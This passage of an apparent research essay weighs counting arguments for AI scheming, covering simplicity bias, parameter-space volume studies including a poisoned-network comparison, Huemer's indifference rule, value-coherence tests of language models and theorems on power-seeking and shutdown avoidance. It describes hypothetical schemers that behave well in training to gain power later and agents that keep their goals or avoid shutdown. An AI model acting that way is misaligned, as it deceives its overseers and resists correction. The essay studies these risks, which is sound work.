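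Whether this advantage is negligible depends on why, and how strongly, SGD favours simplicity. Carlsmith's preferred explanation is that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other tasks, which improves the score, and 50 parameters would hardly matter for that. But if the probability of a program of length k is 2^−k, a program 50 bits shorter is about 10^15 times more probable.

A very strong preference for simplicity would also imply that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, we should expect a schemer that wants hydrogen even after training entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that most stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to their training.

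Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. By its logic, SGD should produce networks that overfit, because such a network could give the same answer to every new problem, which is simpler than answering correctly. This parody is weaker than the first one, because the network would also have to store the training answers. For addition, the whole program would be longer than one that simply adds.

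They also argue that the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it could succeed. This is evidence about inductive bias, but it probably isn't decisive. Language models can learn that the word "not" reverses the right answer to a question, so training can overcome the bias when the task rewards sensitivity to small changes in the input.

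### From parameters to functions

Belrose sees no reason to expect results about Turing machines to apply to SGD, which changes a network's parameters rather than the bits of a program. Hubinger would be happy to count parameter settings instead, but thinks we don't yet understand parameter space well enough to do so effectively. One advantage of counting parameter settings is that we don't need the principle of indifference to decide how to weight them, because developers draw the starting values from a known distribution, usually a uniform or bell-shaped one.

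This distribution over parameters leads to a very uneven distribution over functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the research. In 2019 Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that drawing a network's parameters at random makes some functions many orders of magnitude more probable than others. The probability falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex, as it does for programs. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues found that networks generalise worse in a regime that weakens this bias towards simple functions. The bias also occurs in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, according to the survey of earlier work in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026).

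Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program for every function, so these studies use substitutes, such as how much a compression program can shorten a list of the function's outputs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects networks to program length more directly. It shows that keeping a network's weights small, which developers commonly do in training, very strongly favors functions with short programs.

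A preference for simple functions doesn't by itself explain why networks generalise. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that classical learning theory has a theorem on which good results on the training data reliably indicate good results on new data, if the class of functions a network can compute is limited enough. The classes that modern networks can compute are too large for this theorem to be useful. Newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with generalisation.

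We can make a connection by adding an assumption about the right function. Suppose we draw parameters at random until we find a network that fits all m training examples, and let p be the share of parameter space that computes the right function. A network that is wrong on at least a tenth of all inputs has a probability of at most 0.9^m of fitting m random examples. On average, the bad networks that fit them all therefore take up at most 0.9^m of the space. The odds of finding one of these, and not the right function, are at most about

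0.9^m / p

If p is 2^−100, the ratio is about 1 to 85 after 700 examples. The number of bad functions doesn't matter, because the calculation depends only on volume. But p must not be too small, and the network's design alone can't guarantee that, because p also depends on which function is right.

### Random sampling compared with SGD

In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of parameter space than those that don't. If this explains why networks generalise, then randomly sampling parameter settings that fit the data should work about as well as SGD. Mingard and colleagues had argued in 2021 that SGD behaves much like this kind of sampling, although Pakman and colleagues note that their argument relied on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks.

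Later tests gave conflicting results. In 2024 Peleg and Hein drew parameters at random until a network fitted the training data, and these networks did worse on new examples than networks trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples, because random guesses almost never fit more. In 2026 Yang and colleagues used methods from physics to estimate the volumes for larger data sets. In many cases, typical networks that fitted the data generalised at least as well as those trained by SGD.

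Pakman and colleagues suspected the amount of data explained the difference. They trained small networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. To estimate how many parameter settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids accuracy combinations it has already visited often. The table shows the percentage of new images their basic network classified correctly. Guessing would get 10 per cent.

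| Training images | Digits, random sampling | Digits, SGD | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 56.3 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 75.7 |

Random sampling does much better than a count of functions would suggest, and SGD's advantage over it is smaller with 300 or 600 images than with 30. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as the data grow. It is less clear that more data would eventually close the gap. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap grew slightly in three of their six combinations of network and data set, though SGD's results vary by several points from run to run. The method is also slow, taking 645 hours for one estimate on these tiny networks.

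### The volume around a trained network

Random sampling is impractical for a language model because the chance of drawing a matching network is too small. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates this chance for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. The estimated probability that random starting values would give a network with almost exactly the same predictions as the trained model is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

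Scherlis and Belrose get this figure by starting from the trained parameters and moving in a random direction until the network's predictions change by more than a small fixed amount. They repeat this for many directions and calculate a volume from the distances. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all of the volume comes from a few directions in which the distance is unusually long, and random directions almost always miss them. The simplest version of the method therefore usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by favouring directions in which the predictions change slowly, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

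The method distinguishes poisoned networks from ordinary ones. Scherlis and Belrose trained a network with 3.4 million parameters to classify small photographs, and then a poisoned version. By the end of training, the region around the poisoned network was smaller than the region around the ordinary one. The volume hypothesis predicts this, and it may explain why SGD doesn't find such networks unless the training objective favors them. For much of training, however, until around 30,000 steps, the poisoned network had the larger region. Scherlis and Belrose explain that a network's region shrinks as it learns, and that poisoning at first only slowed the learning. Later the poisoned network overfitted, which made its region the smaller one.

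These estimates cover only the region around one trained network, but the total probability of a type of behaviour also depends on how many such regions there are. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, make a related point about networks that fit the data. Doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 2^N, where N is the number of parameters, so differences in width can matter enormously. But many small regions can still add up to a large volume.

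SGD may also not reach regions of parameter space with probability proportional to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly in proportion to volume among networks that fit the data equally well. They find it more plausible that the proportionality holds approximately between large regions, though not within them.

### The volume that leads to scheming

Some people still expect a count over parameters to favour harmful goals. In a discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a commenter imagines every possible setting of the weights in a transformer with a quadrillion layers. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but the commenter thinks only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. To make friendliness likely, we would have to build a lot of specific information into the distribution over weights.

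The essay's author replies, much as Gyges does with proteins, that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution often produces animals with legs. The commenter largely accepts that training matters more than the initial count. For illustration, they put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at about 1 in 10^9999, but raise it to perhaps 20 per cent if the network starts from a model trained on human data, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. On these figures, we can infer almost nothing about the final probability from the number of unfriendly settings.

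The AI researcher Alex Turner concluded from the original dispute that a sound counting argument would have to compare the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming with the volume that doesn't. It would have to consider how many ways a network can implement each kind of behaviour, including ways that differ only by exchanging units. Turner thinks this is much harder than counting functions, and that anyone who could do it could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalise.

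The success of ordinary networks can't replace such an estimate. Training examples rule out networks that give wrong answers, so the odds of a bad network in the calculation above fall as m grows, but they don't rule out schemers that give right answers. If these schemers take up a share s of parameter space, and other networks that answer equally well take up a share h, then under random sampling the odds of a schemer are s/h however many examples we use.

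Nobody appears to have published an estimate of s/h for any network. Scherlis and Belrose only hope that methods like theirs will eventually help detect scheming. To apply their method, we would need one network known to be a schemer and another known not to be, and we would have to measure their behaviour in situations where they act differently. On ordinary inputs, a schemer that hides its goal gives the same outputs as a helpful system, so the method would count both as the same behaviour.

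To avoid some of these problems, Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating what share of starting values leads to a given behaviour after training, instead of measuring the region around the final network. This share is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, so we wouldn't need to assume that the probability is proportional to volume.

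## Whether goals are the right thing to be indifferent about

Counting functions and counting programs lead to different predictions about the same network, so anyone who spreads probability evenly needs a reason to count one thing rather than another. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that if one variable explains another, we should apply the principle of indifference to the first and derive the second's probabilities from it. Under this rule, equal probabilities over an AI's possible goals make sense only if nothing more basic explains which goal it has.

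### Huemer's rule

Suppose someone drew a marble from a bag in which every marble is red, blue or green. If the marble was red, they made sure a lamp was on. Otherwise they made sure it was off. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we treat the lamp's two states as equally likely, but 1/3 if we treat the marble's three possible colours as equally likely. Huemer's answer is 1/3, because the marble's colour explains the lamp's state.

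Huemer treats causes as more basic than effects, and parts as more basic than the wholes they make up. He bases this order on how things depend on one another in the world, not on which concept we learn or define first. For example, suppose scientists put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful and 50,000 pleasant. Treating "pain", "pleasure" and "neither" as equally likely would give pain a probability of 1/3. But the physical state determines whether the brain is in pain, so Huemer treats the physical states as equally likely instead, which gives pain a probability of 100,000/4,000,000, or 0.025.

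The rule also applies to continuous quantities. Sue's 100-mile drive took between one and two hours, and we want the probability that it took less than an hour and a half. If the duration is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/2. If her average speed is uniformly distributed between 50 and 100 miles per hour, the answer is 2/3, because she had to average more than 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer chooses 2/3, since her speed caused the trip's duration. This is reasonable if Sue simply drove at her usual pace. But if she had an appointment and chose her speed to arrive on time, the planned duration explains the speed, and the rule gives 1/2. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing something about how the trip came about.

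The cube factory raises the same difficulty. In a blog post, *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, Huemer argues that the number of molecules in a cube determines both its edge length and its volume. That number is almost exactly proportional to the volume, so volume should be uniformly distributed, and the probability that the edge length is in the lower half of its range is 1/8. A reader objected that the manufacturer's intention comes before the number of molecules, and that anyone who wants to be sure of making cubes has to measure the edges, which favours 1/2. The objection is good by Huemer's own standard, since whatever sets the machine also determines how many molecules each cube contains. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, says it isn't obvious to him how the rule applies to the cubes.

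Huemer admits that his rule doesn't settle every case, because sometimes neither description is more basic than the other. We may also not know what the most basic level is. He suggests using the most basic level we know of and revising our probabilities if we discover a deeper one.

Smithson's main objection is that we can disagree even after choosing a level. Suppose a process produces either A or B each time, and we know nothing else about it. Huemer thinks a fixed chance of producing A explains the sequence of results, so he gives that chance a uniform distribution. After 98 As in a row, the probability of another A is then 0.99. Smithson adds the hypothesis that the chance stays fixed for these 98 trials and then drops to zero, which fits the observations just as well. If the two hypotheses start with equal probabilities, the probability of another A is only about 0.495.

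Both hypotheses concern the laws behind the process, so Huemer's rule gives no reason to prefer either. The same problem arises when comparing a helpful system with a schemer, because both behave well throughout training and differ only in what they do afterwards.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they think many people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it. Their parody about overfitting is based on counting what networks could do on new inputs, while the argument for scheming is based on counting goals. If goals explain behaviour, Huemer's rule allows us to be indifferent over goals but not over behaviour. Someone could then reject the parody and still accept the argument for scheming.

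"Goal realism" is the view that goals are explanatorily basic. It fits a picture in which a network has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. If training replaced paperclips with staples in the slot, the same engine would immediately start planning how to make staples.

Belrose and Pope prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many rules of thumb that different situations activate. People may then attribute a goal to the network based on its behaviour, and this description can be useful without referring to anything separate inside the network.

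Huemer discusses a similar disagreement about laws of nature. If laws govern events, they are more basic than events, and we can be indifferent over the possible laws. If laws only summarise events, we have to be indifferent over sequences of events, and past events are then no evidence about future ones.

If goals only summarise behaviour, as goal reductionism holds, and nothing is more basic than behaviour, Huemer's rule assigns the same probability to every possible behaviour. This is the same as counting functions, which wrongly predicts that networks will overfit. Belrose and Pope avoid this result by rejecting the principle of indifference in general. Someone who keeps Huemer's rule has to find something more basic than both goals and behaviour to apply it to.

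### Three arguments against goal realism

Belrose and Pope first argue that a separate goal slot is inefficient, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They quote Beren Millidge, who explains that a system able to pursue any goal must keep information irrelevant to its current one and can't take full advantage of shortcuts that work only for a particular task.

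How much this matters depends on the range of tasks. Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, gives the example of a bond trader whose rules of thumb work better than reasoning through every trade but would fail with cryptocurrencies. The need for speed and a narrow range of tasks favour such rules, while varied tasks favour general reasoning about how to achieve things. He thinks humans are somewhere in between. We can plan for a task we have never done before, but we also reach for a cookie we didn't want until we walked past the jar.

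The second argument is that even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The hospital's actions depend on the plans the language model generates as well as on the classifier.

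Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and the classifier gives such plans the lowest risk. The planner chooses one of them about 1 per cent of the time when N = 10 and almost always when N = 10,000, even though its objective is the same. Belrose and Pope add that increasing N wouldn't lead the planner to blackmail the hospital or hack its own server, because such plans lack the simple features that the classifier associates with safety.

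The example shows that we can't infer a system's behaviour from its internal objective. However, the planner's choices follow the classifier's estimates more closely as N grows, so the objective explains more of what a powerful search does. A hospital that never operates is also a bad outcome, though not a case of scheming. Belrose and Pope concede that a real internal search would probably not be a single round of random proposals, but they think it would still use an internal classifier's scores in much the same way.

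Their third argument concerns a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Natural selection can't favour one aim over the other, and Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow Alex Rosenberg, another philosopher, who replied that Fodor was wrong to assume the frog has an inner goal with precise content. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Belrose and Pope argue that training likewise only has to produce systems that behave well in likely situations.

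But if someone flicks small black pellets past the frog, it will either snap at them or not, whatever we say about its aims. The worry about schemers is similarly about what a system will do in situations that training didn't include, such as a real opportunity to take power. Belrose and Pope themselves say that a difference in goals must show up as a difference in behaviour in some possible situation. We can therefore restate the question about goals as one about behaviour outside training, which goal reductionism doesn't answer. Belrose and Pope say it is still an open question which learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

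### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some human actions. If he buys a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York, he represents that goal and how the ticket helps him achieve it. An AI that plans this way would have goals that are more than a summary of its behaviour. Carlsmith also says he hasn't yet heard much reason to accept Huemer's rule, so he isn't sure how much it matters whether goals are basic.

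The ticket example is good evidence that goals can explain behaviour, but Huemer's rule applies to whatever is more basic in the explanation. The wish to visit New York has more basic causes, perhaps a friend who lives there. Carlsmith can accept this, since his argument doesn't depend on the rule, but he then needs another justification for counting goals.

The other reply is that the argument assumes a goal-directed system and asks only which goal it has, so Carlsmith's estimate of about 25 per cent is conditional on getting such a system. If the probability of that were 40 per cent, for instance, the overall probability of a schemer would be 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. Evidence that an AI has no coherent goals would reduce the first factor but not change the second.

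Carlsmith concedes that the two questions are hard to keep apart. A system can answer many everyday requests well by using learned habits, but a schemer behaves well because it calculates that doing so will lead to power later. Scheming may therefore need a more organised kind of goal than the training tasks do. He thinks confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided.

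If goals and abilities are intertwined, schemers could also be worse at their tasks. Carlsmith imagines two people applying for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, while the other is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate the wages. The advocate would probably do the job worse because it would distress them. If schemers have a similar handicap, training can select against them. But Carlsmith notes that spies often work successfully for governments they despise.

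### Whether language models have stable values

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes two ways to study goals. Behavioural approaches attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps explain and predict what it does. Mechanistic approaches assume that goals correspond to distinct internal states of the network, and look for those states. Most of the evidence on language models' values is behavioural.

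In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive, had fewer cycles (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x), and made choices that fitted a utility function better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested in *Incoherent Values?* whether such preferences carry over to new cases. They took statements from the earlier study and, with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, wrote three less attractive and three more attractive variations of each. Each statement and its variations formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after checks. Each model compared every step with 30 other statements, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model with coherent values should choose each step at least as often as the step below it.

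Across 16 model configurations, the full order held in 59.5 per cent of cases on average. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they preferred the more attractive one 97 per cent of the time. They therefore ranked the versions reliably in direct comparisons, but less consistently when comparing each version with something else. The table shows how often the full order held for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

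| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the middle one in both conditions, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with size. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. With reasoning, the order held in 89 per cent of cases about life and species but only 39 per cent of cases about personal freedom.

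The test is strict, because a single changed answer out of 20 can break the order, and seven different rates in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 cases. But a model that always rejects the ladder's statement also passes, because its rate never falls. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose rates changed little from step to step.

Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether a statement's position on its ladder helps predict choices they had held back. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the predictions scored 91.8, compared with 66.4 when they shuffled the positions. So the models' preferences are far from random, even though no single ranking accounts for all their choices.

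Other studies found other kinds of instability. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that models expressed in short and long answers. The two were only very weakly correlated in models that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. Values also varied more on contentious political and social questions than on everyday dilemmas. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question five times. Both gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions in a subjective task, predicting the emoji in a tweet, but were stable in mathematics. Inconsistency in predicting emoji is little evidence about models' goals.

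These results fit learned tendencies that vary with the subject and wording better than they fit a single goal stored in a separate part of the model. But choosing between sentences is different from working towards an outcome over days or weeks, and training on long tasks might produce more coherent goals.

### If data and parameters come first

A network's initial parameters, training data and training procedure explain both its behaviour and any goal it has. So under Huemer's rule, we should apply the principle of indifference to these causes rather than to goals or behaviour.

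In practice, this leaves little to be indifferent about. Developers choose the data, the procedure and the distribution of starting values, so the probability of a schemer is the share of starting values that lead to one. Nobody knows that share, though we do know the share of painful states in Huemer's brain example.

An outsider may not know which data the developers used, but developers choose data they expect to produce the behaviour they want, much as the manufacturer of the cubes has a certain size in mind. Although their choice may have unintended results, the reasons for it don't justify treating all goals as equally probable.

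Even someone who knew every detail of the training set-up might be unable to work out which goal it leads to. They could assign equal probabilities to the possible goals, but the probabilities would again depend on how they listed the goals. Huemer's rule is to start from the causes, which they already know, so it can't help them choose a list.

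## Random utility functions in proofs about power-seeking

Even if we can't work out which goal a system will get from training, we might be able to predict what it will do, because agents with very different goals can have reasons to do the same things. Carlsmith's second step relies on this kind of idea, since it requires scheming to be a good way to pursue almost any long-term goal.

Bostrom calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to them. The thesis is that achieving certain instrumental goals would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

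Bostrom gives five examples: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that only wanted to make 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources, because it could keep checking that it had really made 32, as long as no other action served its goal better. Bostrom thinks we can therefore predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing "virtually nothing" about its final goals.

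The thesis combines a claim about what would be useful to agents with a claim about what they will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that the second doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we have to compare what the agent would gain with what it would give up, and both depend on what the agent wants.

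We also need a way to decide what most goals favour. Gallow proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires make one action better, and infinitely many make the other better. We can't say which group is larger without a measure or a probability distribution over desires. The formal versions of the thesis make different assumptions about this measure or distribution.

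### Swapping rewards between states

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a fixed reward in each. The agent acts optimally, meaning that no other way of acting would get it more reward. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and form a family from it by swapping which states get which rewards, rather than choosing a distribution over reward functions. They say that one action beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many members favour the first action as the second.

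Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room, where it can stay in either of two places. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only its final state matters. If the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to the three final states. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of these, and in the other four the agent does better by entering the room. The same is true of any three different rewards. If the room has n places to stay, the agent avoids shutdown in n/(n + 1) of the assignments.

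The general proof works by pairing reward functions. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where it also has extra options. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives another reward function in the family that makes going right better. Going left therefore can't be better for more than half of the family.

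Turner and colleagues apply their results to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions over the game's states, although few of these functions resemble the game's actual scoring.

Turner and colleagues add that the results hold even if we know the agent's reward function, but in that case they don't help us predict what it will do. If shutdown has a reward of 10 and the two places in the room have 5 and 0, the agent will shut down, even though four of the six assignments would have led it into the room. To predict an unknown agent's behaviour, we also have to assume that the members of the family are about equally likely. They acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" gives every member equal weight, and that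 some may be more likely than others in practice.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow assigns probabilities directly to an agent's desires. To represent the desires, he gives each way the world could turn out a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that world. In his model, the expected number is the same for every world, values above and below it are equally likely, and learning how much the agent wants one world doesn't change the probabilities for how much it wants the others.

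Under these assumptions, an agent making a single choice between two actions is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. But Gallow finds three biases when there are more than two options or when one choice leads to another.

If we also assume that the utilities of all worlds have the same bell-shaped distribution, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to. Averages over more worlds tend to be closer to the middle of the distribution, so an action with a more predictable result is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose one action leads to a single world for certain, another leads to one of two equally likely worlds, and a third leads to one of four. If all seven worlds are different, the agent chooses these actions with probabilities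 of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29.

The agent is also biased towards keeping its desires in many simple cases. For example, it might be able to keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or change its desires so that it will choose a. It does better by keeping its desires if it prefers either "keep and get a" or "keep and get b" to "change and get a". If the utilities of these three worlds have the same distribution, the probability that it does better by keeping its desires is 2/3.

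Similarly, the agent is biased towards having more choices later. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, the probability that today's is its favourite is 1/10, so it will probably wait.

This bias does not always favour survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Almost all possible plans begin with playing, so an agent that commits to a plan at the start is, other things equal, much more likely to play than to take the safe option. In Pac-Man, by contrast, the player keeps its options open by staying alive.

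Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's worries about superintelligence only weakly, if at all.

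### Treating all outcomes alike

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes weaker assumptions about the distribution. His agent has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of a finite number of outcomes and maximises expected utility. He calls the utility function randomly generated if its distribution meets three conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable they are. Statisticians call such utilities exchangeable.
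- No utility function is ruled out in advance, so every set of utility functions with a positive volume has a positive probability.
- The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

A uniform distribution meets these conditions, but so do many others. This avoids part of the problem with the cube factory, where we had to choose between a uniform distribution over length and one over volume. Suppose one person thinks that utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, and another thinks that their square roots are. They disagree about the probability that an outcome's utility is below 1/2, which is 0.5 for the first and about 0.71 for the second. But they agree that each of three outcomes has a probability of 1/3 of being the best. Taking the square root of every utility doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so it can't change a prediction that depends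 only on that order.

The choice of scale matters again when the agent has to weigh risks. Suppose it can have outcome A for certain or a lottery with equal chances of B and C. It chooses A if A is the best of the three, and the lottery if A is the worst. If A is in the middle, it chooses A when A's utility is closer to that of the best outcome than to that of the worst. Under exchangeability, A has a 1/3 probability of being in each position, which implies only that the probability of choosing A is between 1/3 and 2/3. That probability is 0.5 if the utilities are independent and uniform, and about 0.46 if their square roots are independent and uniform instead.

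Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. However, most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so one option rarely offers everything that another does.

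To cover more cases, Tarsney also compares positions after swapping outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. The comparison can fail to give a prediction even when one position clearly has more options. In one of his examples, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives the agent a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, going down offers everything that going up does and more. But outcome 3 has the same probability in all the lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and these two preferences are equally likely.

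Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all positions, by power or anything else, always predicts which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Under one option, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other nine get a probability of 1/9 each. Under the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, and the rest get 1/12 each.

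| Agent's utilities | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Exchangeability allows almost all random agents to be easy to please, or almost all to be hard to please, as long as every outcome is equally likely to be the exception. So we can't predict the choice from the three conditions without knowing more about the agent's goals.

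### How finely to list the outcomes

Exchangeability also requires a list of outcomes. Suppose a system can shut itself down (outcome A), or keep running and then either sort files (B) or answer letters (C). If the utilities of A, B and C are exchangeable and there are no ties, each outcome is the best with probability 1/3, so a system that picks the best outcome keeps running with probability 2/3. If we counted B and C as a single outcome, "keep running", the same assumptions would give a probability of 1/2. If we kept B and C separate but split A into three outcomes, for instance by letting the system choose between three shutdown messages, they would give 2/5.

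| Outcomes with exchangeable utilities | Probability that the system keeps running |
|---|---|
| Shut down, sort files, answer letters | 2/3 |
| Shut down, keep running | 1/2 |
| Shut down with one of three messages, sort files, answer letters | 2/5 |

In general, if shutting down allows j outcomes and running allows k, the probability of running is k/(j + k). Suppose shutting down leads to A, and running allows B or C. If A, B and C are exchangeable, the better of B and C beats A with probability 2/3, so "shut down" and "keep running" can't also be exchangeable, because each would then have probability 1/2. Exchangeability makes the scale of utility less important, but the answer still depends on how the possibilities are listed, as it did for the colour of a book.

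Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, turns this into a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, where the agent might count sheep, for example, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then developers could prevent the danger by building a Dreamland. Defenders could also say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it means we can't predict what an agent will do just by counting states.

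One could object that Dreamland is artificial, since in ordinary cases a running system can still make choices and one that has shut down can't, however finely we describe the outcomes. This is a good reason to think that survival leaves more futures open, but the number of futures matters much less if the agent values them similarly. For this reason, a reader of Gallow's paper objected to his assumption that how much an agent wants one world is no evidence of how much it wants the others. Real agents will probably value similar worlds similarly.

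The effect can be large. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C have the same normal distribution and A's is independent of the others. If B's and C's are also independent of each other, the system keeps running with probability 2/3. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the probability falls to 0.55. With 1,000 tasks to choose from instead of two, the probability is 0.999 if all the utilities are independent, but only about 0.59 if the tasks' utilities have a correlation of 0.99 with one another.

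Tarsney's conditions allow correlations, but only if the correlation is the same for every pair of outcomes. We need information about an agent's goals to decide which outcomes it will treat as similar. The same reader argued that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is how often the actual training procedure produces each one.

### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad argues that even a sound proof that most agents seek some power would not show that they are dangerous. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, we would need to show that a wide range of agents want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others,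 but they don't prove this.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares does include such trade-offs. In this model, an agent divides resources between regions of the universe, one of which contains humans. It takes resources from the human region whenever it can gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose in that region. Thorstad replies that the result depends on how much weight the agent gives each region. If its designers give the human region a large weight, the agent will move resources into that region instead.

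He makes a similar point about swapping rewards. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we assign four different values to these actions in every possible way, helping her has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 assignments. But this gives us no reason to expect a person with even moderate moral motivation to harm her. The count would be informative only if each assignment were about equally likely to match the person's values. For an AI system, this amounts to assuming that its designers have little influence over which outcomes it values.

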